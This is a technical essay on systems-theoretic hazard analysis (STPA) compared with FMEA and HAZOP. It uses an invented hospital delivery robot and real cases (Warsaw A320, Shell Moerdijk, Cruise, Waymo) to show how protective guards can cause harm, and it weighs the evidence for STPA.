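Leveson and Thomas say that some flaws can be obvious from the drawing alone, and this drawing shows three. The planner and the guard command the same wheels, but neither receives feedback about what the other is doing. The fire alarm isn't connected to either of them. The porters, who are most likely to find the robot in their way, have no command that releases its brake.

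In step 3, the analysts identify **unsafe control actions**. For each command, they ask when it would be hazardous to withhold it, give it, give it at the wrong time, or keep it active for the wrong length of time. These are some of the answers for the guard's "stop" command.

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The guard does not command a stop when the robot is driving towards a stair | H-2 |
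| Given | The guard commands a stop when the robot is in a fire doorway during an alarm | H-3 |
| Given | The guard commands a stop when the robot is in the path of a bed on its way to surgery | H-3 |
| Wrong time or order | The guard commands a stop when the stair is already less than 70 centimetres away | H-2 |
| Wrong duration | The guard releases the brake while the robot is on a ramp without drive power | H-1, H-2 |
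| Wrong duration | The guard holds the brake after the danger has passed, with a bed waiting to get by | H-3 |

HAZOP teams ask similar questions, prompted by guide words such as "no", "early" and "late". In STPA, the team asks them about commands, and every entry must state the context that makes the command unsafe. Here the team therefore has to examine the stop command, which designers usually assume is safe. Stopping is probably safe in an empty corridor, but it is unsafe in a fire doorway.

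Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts not to leave an unsafe command off the list just because a safeguard exists. A planner's command to drive towards a stair stays on the list even though the drop sensor should catch it, because the safeguard may be inadequate and because nobody would design the planner to issue that command. This contradicts the last step in the argument for guards, that nobody has to trust the controller.

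Thomas adds a test for contradictions. Let HP(c) mean that giving the command in context c causes a hazard, and HN(c) that withholding it does. Let R(c) mean that the controller's rules require the command in that context. A safe set of rules must satisfy

HP(c) ⇒ ¬R(c) and HN(c) ⇒ R(c).

If HP(c) and HN(c) are both true, no set of rules can satisfy both conditions. Suppose the robot is driving through a fire doorway during an alarm and someone steps in front of it. If the guard stops the robot, the robot blocks the exit (H-3), and if the guard doesn't, the robot hits the person (H-1). A better trigger can't solve this, so the designers have to give the guard another action, such as backing out, or keep the robot from getting into that position. Thomas finds the same conflict in a train's door controller when a fire breaks out between stations, since open doors let passengers fall out and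 closed doors trap them. Thomas suggests adding a way through to the next carriage.

In step 4, the analysts identify loss scenarios, which describe why each unsafe control action might occur. Wrong process models can cause two of the robot's unsafe control actions.

The hospital puts a black mat in a fire doorway. The drop sensor gets no reflection, so the guard's process model changes to "edge ahead" and the guard stops the robot. The alarm then sounds. The guard keeps the brake on because its process model has no variable for doorways or alarms.

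The robot's bumper touches a trolley in a narrow corridor, and the guard stops the robot. Someone moves the trolley away. The guard is designed to hold the brake until the planner sends a reset, but the planner receives no signal that the guard has acted. The wheel sensors correctly report that the robot is standing still. The planner treats this as waiting for a pedestrian, so it sends no reset. The status screen reads "on its way". A porter checks the screen, takes a patient's bed into the corridor and finds the robot there with its brake locked.

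In the second scenario, every part works as designed, but two controllers, the planner and the porter, have wrong models. The two scenarios lead to five new requirements.

1. The planner must not send the robot into a fire doorway or a narrow bed route unless there is room for it to leave at the far end.
2. The fire alarm must send a signal to the planner, which must then take the robot to a place clear of the exits.
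3. The guard must report every stop, and the reason for it, to the planner and the status screen.
4. Porters must be able to release the brake and push the robot aside.
5. After stopping for a drop, the guard must check the floor with a second kind of sensor and release the brake if the floor is there.

A part-by-part FMEA could well produce the fifth requirement, because a drop sensor that wrongly detects no floor is an ordinary failure mode. It might also produce the fourth, from a worksheet row for a brake that sticks. It would be unlikely to produce the first three, because the planner's route through the doorway involves no failure, and the links in the second and third requirements don't exist yet, so a worksheet of parts has no row for them.

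An FMEA might also find a failure but misjudge its severity. The robot's worksheet rated a needless stop triggered by the drop sensor at only 3, but the same stop in a fire doorway could lead to deaths. A team can score the worst case in an FMEA, but the worksheet doesn't require them to list the places where the robot might stop.

### How far STPA escapes the listing problem

The example doesn't show that STPA would have found the fire door, because H-3 was on the list from the first step. If the fire officer had missed that meeting, the rest of the analysis might have gone smoothly without H-3. STPA's supporters have two arguments that parts of the method are complete, and both are sound within limits.

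Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete". A controller either gives a command or doesn't, so an unsafe control action is either a needed command that was missing or a harmful one that was given. Suppose the guard should hold the robot's brake from time a to time b. If it actually holds the brake from s to e, its timing can be wrong only because it starts at the wrong time (s ≠ a) or ends at the wrong time (e ≠ b). Leveson and Thomas count braking too hard or too gently as a form of giving an unsafe command.

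This guarantees that every unsafe stop belongs somewhere in the table, but not that the team has thought of them all. The table has the same four categories whether each row has one entry or fifty.

Thomas's 2012 report goes further by generating the contexts automatically. The analysts supply the hazards, the controllers, their commands, and the variables that the hazards mention, with the possible values of each. A program then lists every combination, and the engineers only have to strike out the harmless ones. If variable i has nᵢ possible values, each command has

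2 × n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ

cases to check, where the 2 stands for giving or withholding it. Timing needs further checks.

Suppose the robot's analysts list only H-1 and H-2. The variables might then be whether a person is in the way and whether there is a drop ahead, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases. The team can check all eight and correctly report that it has left none out. H-3 adds three variables, which bring the total to 64 cases: whether the robot is in a fire doorway, whether an alarm is sounding, and whether a bed needs to pass. The dangerous stops are among the 56 cases the team never checked. The values matter as much as the variables. If "person in the way" can only be yes or no, the table has no separate case for a nurse who runs towards the robot.

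In Thomas's train example, whether a control action counts as hazardous depends on which losses the analysts choose. Doors that stay closed at an ordinary station count as harmless because none of the listed hazards covers inconvenience to passengers. If the analysts added inconvenience, the same behaviour would become a hazardous control action.

STPA gives analysts a chance to correct the hazard list. Leveson and Thomas advise that if a team finds an important unsafe command that matches no listed hazard, a hazard is probably missing and the team should add it. A team that asked when a stop could do harm might discover the fire doorway this way, but only if someone thought of the doorway and recognised that it matters.

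The other argument concerns the causes of unsafe commands. Practitioners told Thomas that STPA's third step worked well but that the fourth felt ad hoc. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, responds with four classes of scenario. The classes amount to three yes-or-no questions, which are as follows for a robot that stands still in a fire doorway during an alarm.

- Did the brake receive a stop command? If not, the fault is in the controlled process (class 4). The battery may be flat, or a hose may have jammed a wheel.
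- If it did, did the guard send the command? If not, the fault is on the path between them (class 3). Another controller may have sent it, or an old command may have arrived late.
- If the guard did send it, did its inputs show that the robot was in a fire doorway during an alarm? If they did, the fault is in the guard's own behaviour (class 1), perhaps because its rules put drops first. If they didn't, the fault is in the feedback (class 2), as with a guard that has no alarm signal.

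The answers cover every possibility, so each cause of the blocked doorway belongs to one of the four classes. Combining these classes with the four kinds of unsafe control action gives 16 templates, and a reviewer can see at once if an analysis has left one empty. The flat battery, which appeared in neither of the earlier scenarios, shows that changing the guard's rules alone can't keep the doorway clear.

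Within each class, though, analysts still have to list the specific causes. Thomas suggests asking people who know the system why a controller might behave that way, or working through a general model of a controller that includes its responsibilities, rules, process model and other inputs. Thomas's lists of common causes are open-ended and finish with "etc." A team can use the method to show that it has considered feedback, but not that it has thought of the black mat.

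Thomas reports that in all 14 listed projects, which range from nuclear power to software at Google, the new method found critical scenarios that people had overlooked. It also takes longer to teach. The results come from the method's developer, and they show that the earlier analyses had gaps, but not how many remain. Thomas says the formal structure could make it possible to prove that a set of scenarios is complete, but any such proof would apply only to the control structure the analysts drew.

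Like a hazard list, that drawing can be incomplete. It can leave out controllers, commands and feedback. Leveson and Thomas recommend including in the system whatever its designers have some control over. A manufacturer working alone might reasonably stop at the robot's outer casing and omit the porters, the alarm and the fire doors. A hospital doing the same analysis would probably include all three.

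Some hazards are hard to show in a control structure diagram. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that these diagrams do not usually show purely physical relationships, such as how close two things are or how a fire spreads. The two delivery robots that together block a bed's way at the lift may exchange no commands or feedback, so the diagram would have no arrow between them.

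## Accidents in which the guard worked as designed

The delivery robot that locks its brake in a fire doorway is an invented example, but guards have contributed to real accidents in similar ways. A guard is also a controller with a process model, usually a very small one, and it applies its rule to that model even when the model is wrong. In the four cases below, a protective function followed its rule and made matters worse. Other errors contributed to each case, and in at least one the investigators considered those errors more important.

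### Warsaw: brakes locked on a wet runway

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with 70 people on board. The aircraft, an Airbus A320, used wheel brakes, thrust reversers and spoilers to slow down on a runway. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and reduce their lift, so that the aircraft's weight presses on the wheels.

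Spoilers or reversers that deploy fully in flight can cause a crash, so the A320 had a guard that kept both locked until the aircraft was on the ground. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), by Poland's Main Commission for accident investigation, lists the conditions for unlocking them. The reversers stayed locked until each main landing leg carried at least 6,300 kilograms, enough to compress its shock absorber. The spoilers unlocked under the same condition, or when the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots.

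The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and flew the approach about 20 knots faster than usual. They also banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind. But a storm front was crossing the airport, and by touchdown the aircraft had a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The right landing gear leg touched the runway 770 metres from its start. The left leg touched down nine seconds later, 755 metres further along.

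During those nine seconds the pilot tried the wheel brakes, found that they did not work and asked the other pilot to help. The crew also selected full reverse thrust, but the reversers stayed locked. The spoilers and reversers began to deploy only when the left leg touched down, and the wheel brakes took effect about four seconds after that. The runway was so wet that the tyres slid on a film of water. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond. One pilot and one passenger died.

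The guard's designers had assumed that an aircraft that has landed carries weight on both main legs, which is reasonable for an ordinary landing. The A320 weighed nearly 59 tonnes, and the trigger needed only about a fifth of that. At Warsaw, though, the wings were still producing lift and the aircraft was leaning on one leg. The spoilers would have helped meet the guard's condition by removing the lift and pressing both legs onto the runway, but the guard had locked them.

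The delay probably mattered. The investigators put the average deceleration during the rollout at 2.1 metres per second squared. If the aircraft had slowed at that rate from its first contact, at about 87 metres per second, it would have stopped in roughly 1,800 metres, some 200 metres before the end of the runway. This estimate is rough and optimistic, because the brakes would have been less effective at first with so little weight on the wheels.

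The Main Commission nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause, and listed the locked devices among the factors that affected their actions. The crew had continued a landing that was too fast and too far along the runway, although they could still have climbed away and tried again. They had no way to override the lock. The Commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency control that would deploy the spoilers and reversers even if the guard's conditions were not met.

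Such a control would also let a crew deploy them in the air by mistake. The Mars Polar Lander's software probably made the opposite error to the A320's guard by treating a lander in flight as one on the ground. Making a "landed" signal harder to trigger reduces the risk of an accident like the Mars Polar Lander's but increases the risk of one like Warsaw's.

### Moerdijk: a gas outlet that stayed shut

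On the evening of 3 June 2014, operators at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, were restarting a unit after replacing its catalyst, pellets that speed up the reaction. Each of the unit's two reactors fed a separator, which split liquid from gas, and gas from the second separator went to a flare, which burned it. Before production could begin, the operators had to warm the reactors by circulating hot ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid, over the new pellets.

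At Shell's MSPO2 plant in Moerdijk, a guard protected the flare from liquid by closing the gas outlet if the level in the second separator rose too high. The outlet then stayed closed until an operator reopened it. The Dutch Safety Board's report *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid, 2015) reconstructs the explosions that followed one such closure.

- **20:56** The operator began to heat the ethylbenzene. Liquid levels swung up and down and alarms sounded, as the crew expected from earlier restarts.
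- **About 21:30** The operator added more heat because the unit was warming too slowly.
- **22:16** The level in the second separator passed its limit and the guard closed the gas outlet. The same thing had happened earlier in the evening, and the operator had reopened it. This time nobody did, although the level soon fell back below the limit.
- **22:45** The pressure had risen slowly to 7.8 bar.
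- **22:48:03** The first pressure alarm sounded, at 12 bar.
- **22:48:26** The second reactor exploded. The first separator followed about 20 seconds later.

Pieces of the unit landed up to 800 metres away. Two contractors working nearby suffered bruises and second-degree burns.

The gas came from a reaction that Shell had believed impossible. Some of the pellets had stayed dry, and at about 90°C the ethylbenzene began to react with chromate in the catalyst. Hot spots formed where no liquid flowed past to carry the heat away. At about 180°C the ethylbenzene began to react with copper oxide as well, producing large amounts of gas.

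Shell's belief came from a 1977 laboratory test in which ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst then in use when the two were heated to 130°C. The company later approved a different catalyst as a direct replacement after checking how well it performed. Other Shell plants had loaded that catalyst five times before 2014, which must have made it look safe. In 2011 Shell studied dangerous reactions in the unit, but the team took its list of ingredients from a 2002 data sheet that omitted the chromate. The team's software classed copper oxide only as a metal, although it can also supply oxygen to a reaction. The study reported that copper oxide and ethylbenzene were compatible.

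This incomplete list affected more than one protection. The guard on the flare could safely hold the outlet closed only if little gas was forming behind it. The separators also had pressure relief valves, but these were too small for a runaway reaction because their designers had assumed one could not happen in normal production. The outlet and the valves were separate equipment, but both depended on the same belief about the chemistry. An engineer who drew them as two independent ways for gas to escape would have made the same kind of error as the analyst who overlooked the delivery robot's shared scanner.

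Leveson, who uses Moerdijk as a main example, stresses that no physical control failed before the vessels burst. The guard kept liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended, but this also kept gas in the reactors. Thomas's test for contradictions applies here because both closing the outlet and leaving it open were hazardous while the separator was too full and gas was forming.

That contradiction was brief, however. Once the liquid level fell, reopening the outlet would have satisfied both requirements, and it stayed closed for another half hour only because it had to be reopened by hand. Leveson criticises the control system for having no automatic reset and for giving operators little help during a restart, when they needed it most. The operator and the team leader had never restarted this unit after a change of catalyst. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, similarly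 concludes that control systems should keep a process stable during start-up as well as in steady production.

It is less clear how much the closed outlet contributed to the explosion. The Dutch Safety Board includes it in the chain of events, and Shell's investigation lists the resulting pressure as a possible contributor to the overheating. The rising pressure gradually stopped the flow of nitrogen through the reactors, and nitrogen helped spread the liquid over the pellets. So the guard may have promoted the reaction as well as trapping its gas. But the pressure rose extremely fast in the last two minutes, and the Board does not claim that an open outlet would have saved the reactor.

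Shell decided to remove the hazard by warming and activating new catalyst in nitrogen and hydrogen, with no ethylbenzene present, and did so successfully at its plant in Singapore later in 2014. It did not mention the guard on the gas outlet in any of the eight actions in its summary. The omission makes sense if the reaction can no longer occur, but the guard still depends on Shell having found every other way gas could form there.

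### Cruise: pulling over with a pedestrian underneath

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi also hit her and stopped. It then attempted to pull over, according to Cruise's account to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*. The pedestrian was still underneath, and Autoblog (2023) reports that the car dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

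The second movement was a protective action. In self-driving car engineering, a "minimal risk condition" is the state a car should reach when it can't continue its journey, and it corresponds to the safe state of a guard. After many collisions, the side of the road is a better place to stop than a traffic lane, where another vehicle may hit the car or the car may block an ambulance. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), which draws on the external investigation that Cruise commissioned, describes the manoeuvre as an attempt to improve safety that went wrong because the car did not detect the person beneath it.

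Two faults combined here. Pulling over was safe only if nobody was under or close to the car, and the car's process model wrongly indicated that nobody was. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the software lost track of the pedestrian after the first vehicle hit her, and its plan for the pull-over did not account for the car having just run over somebody. Her legs were partly in view of one camera, but the software did not detect that the car was dragging her.

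In the Tempe crash, Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Five years later, another company's software similarly lost track of a pedestrian when her position mattered most. Better tracking would help, but a designer who starts from the action of moving the car can reach a simpler remedy. After any collision with a person, the car should stay where it is unless somebody has confirmed that it can move.

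Cruise adopted part of this. It recalled all 950 of its cars, and Krisher (2023) reported in *GM's Cruise self-driving unit is recalling all its cars to update software* that the updated cars would remain stationary in similar cases. Cruise's defect description, quoted by NHTSA, said the problem could arise when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path, which is specific to the accident that had just happened. A pushchair caught under the bumper or a cyclist trapped at the side might need the same response, but whether the update covers them depends on how the engineers defined "similar".

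In 2024 Cruise issued another recall, this time because its cars sometimes braked unexpectedly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* lists the risk as a collision from behind. Stopping, staying still and pulling over can each injure someone on a public road, so a designer can't choose one of them as the safe state for every situation.

### Legged robots, which fall when they stop

The delivery robot can at least stand still without power, but a two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Cutting the power, the usual protective action, therefore makes it fall.

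The fall can be more dangerous than the hazard that triggered the guard. Suppose a robot is 1.7 metres tall, weighs 60 kilograms and topples like a uniform rod. The fall releases about 500 joules of energy, and the robot's head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. A 100-kilogram delivery robot at its top speed of 1 metre per second has 50 joules of kinetic energy. A real robot would probably crumple at the joints and land less hard than a rod, but it could still hurt anyone within 1.7 metres, including someone it was in no danger of touching when the guard acted. On a staircase it could hurt people further away. Four-legged robots have a lower centre of mass and less far to fall, but they can also collapse if nothing holds their joints.

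IEC 60204-1, the main electrical safety standard for machinery, defines a category 0 stop, which cuts the power at once, and a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to rest under power and then cuts it. A legged robot needs something like category 1, in which it would crouch or sit first and lose power only once it was low and stable.

Crouching, however, needs working motors, a charged battery, a reading of which way is up, and software that can balance. Much of this belongs to the controller that the guard is supposed to override. If the balancing software has failed, the guard can either command a crouch that the robot can't perform or cut the power and let it fall. R, the set of states from which the protective action still works, may therefore be empty for the faults that matter most. An F-16 has the same difficulty, but its guard only needs to protect the aircraft from the ground,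 while a robot in a ward may have people on every side.

That leaves measures outside the guard, such as keeping people at least a body length away, holding the robot on an overhead tether, or building joints that resist collapse when the power goes off. The first two are practical in a factory but would defeat most of the purpose of having such a robot in a hospital. In 2025 a working group at ISO, the international standards body, was drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that stay upright only through active control. An industrial standard can assume trained workers and marked-off areas, so it would not by itself determine what such a robot should do beside a patient's bed.

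### Waymo: hundreds of cautious cars

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its driverless taxis there to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases a car also sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and that they had worked during smaller outages.

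In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says that traffic signals began to fail at about noon but that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm it began returning some cars to their depots because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm the number of requests from cars rose well above its usual level and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and sped up parking or recalling the remaining cars.

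According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in that time, about two per car. In more than 96% of these, the car later drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. Waymo knows of two cases in which first responders moved one of its cars by hand.

These numbers include stops caused by ordinary traffic, other drivers and the gridlock that the power cut would have produced without any driverless cars, so they don't measure how many streets the cars blocked. Waymo's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the company accepts that delayed replies contributed to congestion. Images from the evening also show some robotaxis blocking others, according to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law. In such a jam, staff may have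 to free particular cars before the rest can move, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

A simple model with invented figures explains why the trouble appeared so suddenly. Suppose 800 cars are on the road, 30 remote workers are on duty, and each request takes one minute to answer.

- On an ordinary day each car sends one request per hour of driving. That makes about 13 requests a minute, so 13 workers are busy and nobody waits.
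- In a power cut each car sends one request per ten minutes of driving. If all 800 were moving, they would send 80 requests a minute, but the workers can answer only 30.

The queue grows until 500 cars are waiting and the 300 still driving send only 30 requests a minute. Each wait then lasts about 17 minutes (500 ÷ 30). No car has a fault, and an engineer who tested a single car at a dark junction would have recorded a one-minute wait.

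The designers assumed that few cars would need help at once, in which case help would come quickly and asking for it would be safe. Faults in individual cars occur more or less independently, so a small team can handle them, but a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same reason to ask for help at the same time.

This also resolves an apparent conflict between the lessons from Cruise and Waymo. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that a car should wait for remote confirmation before it moves after hitting a pedestrian, and that kind of wait is what held up Waymo's cars. But collisions with pedestrians are rare and seldom happen to many cars at once, so a queue is very unlikely to form. The stakes are also much higher than at a dark traffic light, where waiting unnecessarily usually just causes a delay.

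Waymo has since made two changes to how it controls the fleet as a whole. It added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send.

### Four faults and what they require

Each case illustrates a different way for a guard to cause harm, although Cruise's involved two of them.

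| Fault | Case | Assumption that did not hold | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger infers the wrong state | Warsaw | A landed aircraft has weight on both main legs | An emergency override, which investigators asked Airbus to study |
| The action is safe only in some contexts | Cruise | The roadside is safer than the traffic lane | Stay still after similar collisions |
| Two protections conflict | Moerdijk | Little gas will form while the outlet is closed | Restart without ethylbenzene |
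| Many guards act at once | Waymo | A remote worker will answer promptly | Detect surges and reduce requests during power cuts |

The distinction is useful because a test for one of these faults can miss the others. A team can look for wrong inferences by trying the sensors in odd conditions, such as putting a black doormat under the delivery robot's drop sensor. These tests will not reveal the danger of stopping in a fire doorway, since the sensor may read the floor there correctly. To find that problem, the team has to review the places where the robot might stop.

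Finding conflicts between guards requires comparing them in pairs. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n guards, so four guards make six pairs and twenty make 190. Suppose the hospital adds the blocked fire door to its list and installs a guard that drives the robot clear within ten seconds of an alarm. The robot has to travel 4 metres, which takes four seconds at full speed. But during an evacuation there are people within 2 metres of it, so the speed cap holds it to 0.3 metres per second and the journey takes more than 13 seconds. Both guards work, but the exit stays blocked for longer than the ten-second limit.

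Completing the hazard list can therefore create new problems, because each new entry may bring a guard that interferes with existing guards. LAAS's framework checks whether rules call for incompatible actions, which would help here if its model of the robot included the deadline and the crowd.

Simultaneous action is the hardest of the four to find by testing, because a manufacturer usually tests one machine at a time. A hospital with a dozen delivery robots could look for events that would trigger all their guards at once, such as a power cut, a lost wireless network or a fire alarm. If every robot stops where it is when the network fails, a porter who could easily move one may have to move twelve, some of them in front of lifts.

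### The harm that guards prevent

A defender of guards can object that four accidents prove very little, because investigators write long reports on crashes but not on the times a lock prevents a pilot from deploying the reversers at 10,000 feet. In May 1991 a reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. If the lock on the A320's reversers has prevented even one such accident, it has saved far more lives than were lost at Warsaw.

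The objection's arithmetic is correct. In the first example of the earlier formula for remaining harm, the guard prevented about 84 losses per million hours. It would have to cause as many equally serious losses over the same period before removing it would make the machine safer. A guard can therefore appear in several accident reports and still be well worth keeping.

Prevented losses are hard to count, and none of the accounts of these four cases gives a figure. Waymo reports how many dark signals its cars crossed and how many long stops they made, but not how often a remote worker prevented a crash by telling a car to stay where it was. Without that last number, a reader cannot judge whether the confirmation checks did more good than harm. The F-16 recovery over Arizona is an unusually clear example of a prevented loss, because nobody else was flying the aircraft. Most interventions are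 more ambiguous. For example, when the delivery robot's speed cap slows it near a visitor, the visitor would usually have stepped aside anyway.

Engineers can estimate a guard's benefit by recording every intervention and simulating what would have happened without it. Volvo simulated the Tempe crash with a guard turned on that had been switched off in the actual crash. Such results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they are better than no estimate.

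The harm that guards cause also goes uncounted, especially when it affects people outside the system. If a stopped taxi delays an ambulance, the consequences appear in the patient's records, not the taxi company's. Waymo told the regulator that it could not speculate about emergency workers' experience during the power cut. A detailed accident report about one guard is therefore a poor guide to how often guards cause harm, and could lead readers to overestimate or underestimate the rate.

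Even if a guard prevents more losses than it causes, another design might be better. Airbus could have kept the lock involved at Warsaw and changed its conditions, so the right comparison is between the losses that change would prevent and those it would add. At Moerdijk, an outlet that reopened automatically once the liquid level had fallen would have kept almost all of the protection for the flare, but it might have let some liquid through if the level rose again quickly. Waymo's update involves a similar trade-off, because when a car sends fewer requests in a power cut, a person checks fewer of its decisions.

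## How strong the evidence for the systems-theoretic critique is

Leveson claims that many accidents happen although no part has failed, and that STPA finds hazards that FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP miss. These claims need different evidence, because accidents without failures might be common even if STPA is no better than a good HAZOP at predicting them.

### How often nothing breaks

The explosion at Moerdijk shows that such accidents happen, but not how often. Leveson says most software-related losses today result from errors in the requirements, the statements of what the software has to do.

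Leveson's evidence on software includes Lutz's (1993) *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, which examined the errors found during integration and system testing of NASA's Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo counted as safety-related because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. The most common source was the requirements.

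None of these 209 errors caused a loss, because testing found them first. The proportions might be different among errors that testing misses. Tests mostly check software against its requirements, so they are less likely to catch a missing requirement than a coding mistake, and Lutz's study may understate the share of errors that come from bad requirements. But the sample contains only software, which doesn't wear out, so it can't show how often accidents come from bad requirements rather than worn parts.

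Engineers also keep changing requirements after launch. Lutz and Mikulski's *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* examines requirements changes to the onboard software of seven spacecraft, but only those prompted by problems in flight. Such problems are closer to real operation than problems found in testing, but they are not necessarily accidents. A new requirement can also be a response to a broken part, as when engineers rewrite software to work around a failed instrument.

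*Out of control* (2003) is a booklet on why control systems go wrong, published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. It breaks down 34 past incidents by the phase in which the primary cause arose, as reported in FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. The numbers of incidents below are calculated from the percentages.

| Phase | Share | Incidents |
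|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

About two thirds of the incidents therefore had their main cause in place before the equipment entered service. *Chapter 33. Control*, from the book *What Went Wrong?*, describes an example of a poor specification. A plant relied on a water main for firefighting and had a low-pressure alarm to warn staff when they needed to switch to another supply. When somebody shut off the main by mistake, the water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm didn't sound. The alarm detected low pressure, as specified, but its designers had wanted it to detect a loss of water supply.

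The HSE figures support the view that specification matters a great deal, but they don't measure how many accidents involve no failed part, because they record when somebody made the main mistake and not whether anything broke. If a sensor fails and the specification doesn't say what should happen then, the incident belongs in the specification row even though it began with a broken part. An incident in the maintenance row might involve no broken part, for example if a technician set an alarm to the wrong level.

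The sample is also small. Even if HSE had drawn the 34 incidents at random, the true share for specification could plausibly lie between 29% and 61%. But HSE chose them to raise awareness, and picked cases with obvious defects that people could have prevented. The current edition dates from 2003, but its analysis is unchanged from the first edition of 1995. This analysis can't test Leveson's view that accidents without failures are becoming more common, because that would require comparable counts from at least two periods.

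### What the comparisons found

Accounts of accidents in which nothing failed often claim that an older method could not have predicted them. *Assessment of Hazard Analysis and Implementation of STPA in Process Industry* (Chahal and Mohammed, 2019) describes an incident at a terminal that pumps liquefied natural gas from a tank to ships. In an emergency on the ship, valves at the jetty close within five seconds. The pressure in the line then surges, so a guard opens a dump valve that releases liquid into a drum. During the incident, the drum filled at once. A second guard, which protects the drum from overfilling, closed the valves upstream of the dump valve and cut off the pressure relief.

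Both guards worked as designed, and Chahal and Mohammed say, without testing it, that conventional HAZOP could not have identified the conflict. A team that applied the guide word "more" to the liquid level in the drum would have listed the closing valves as a safeguard, and somebody might then have asked what closing them would do during a surge. The only way to find out whether teams do ask is to have them analyse real systems.

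Leveson acknowledges that there are very few scientific comparisons of STPA with HAZOP, and says that many of the published ones set expert HAZOP teams against STPA beginners or use very simple systems. The comparison Leveson rates most highly, by Jamal and colleagues (2022), covers the carbon dioxide removal system of a fertiliser plant. Before the plant started up, a HAZOP team led by facilitators with decades of experience produced 436 actions, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The HAZOP still missed a requirement to shut off a supply of seal gas whenever the methanator, one of the plant's reactors, tripped. This omission contributed to a later hydrogen fire.

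An STPA team that didn't know about the fire then analysed the same system using only information from before start-up. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and was less familiar with the plant, but it identified the causes of the fire and the corrective actions. It also found problems with conflicting commands and operators' assumptions about the automation that the HAZOP team had not adequately considered.

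This is the best evidence for STPA, because the analysts were blind to the outcome and their findings were checked against a real fire. But the comparison could not have favored HAZOP, because the HAZOP had already failed to predict that fire. Another HAZOP team might have predicted it. Each HAZOP team in the separator study found roughly a third of the scenarios at best, so a second team can easily find something that the first one missed. If a new HAZOP team would have had a 30% chance of finding the seal gas requirement, an STPA team would have had the same chance even if STPA were no better than HAZOP.

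Other details leave room for doubt. The STPA team could ask questions about the plant, and although the answers drew only on material from before start-up, anyone who knew about the fire could have unintentionally given a hint. Leveson doesn't say how many recommendations the team made, and a team that makes enough of them will eventually include the right one. Leveson's co-author Thomas also appears to have co-written the study.

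In an older comparison, *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) applied STPA to TCAS II, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. She compared the results with a fault tree that the research organisation MITRE had built for the US aviation regulator. The tree had nearly 300 boxes for a single hazard, a near collision in mid-air, and Leveson considered it the best she had seen for a complex software-intensive system. She found that STPA covered more inadequate commands and explained them more fully. For instance, one branch of the tree stopped at the pilot being misled by the cockpit display, because MITRE's analysts regarded this as a human-factors problem. Leveson used STPA to examine what information might be missing or misleading, and why.

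The tree also omitted the situation behind the 2002 collision over Lake Constance, in which a pilot received conflicting instructions from TCAS and a controller, and obeyed the controller. Leveson's analysis included it, but she already knew about the accident and concedes that hindsight may have helped. The designers of TCAS knew there might be problems if controllers didn't receive its advice, but accepted this risk for technical reasons. Leveson argues that STPA would have let them examine that decision through simulation.

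Leveson both ran this STPA and judged the comparison, and she doesn't count what each method found. The fault tree was also partly out of date, since it included a box for a message that the designers had dropped years before certification. Leveson also says that MITRE's team had started from each component's incorrect commands, as STPA does, and that much of the STPA analysis could be drawn as a fault tree. The comparison is therefore better evidence for examining human and software causes in more depth than for abandoning fault trees.

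Sulaman and colleagues point out that people involved in developing STPA carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. Two of the studies they review reached conclusions similar to Leveson's. Using STPA, Ishimatsu and colleagues identified every cause in the fault trees for a Japanese cargo spacecraft, as well as causes that the trees did not include. Fleming and colleagues found 19 safety requirements for a new air traffic procedure that were in neither of its official analyses.

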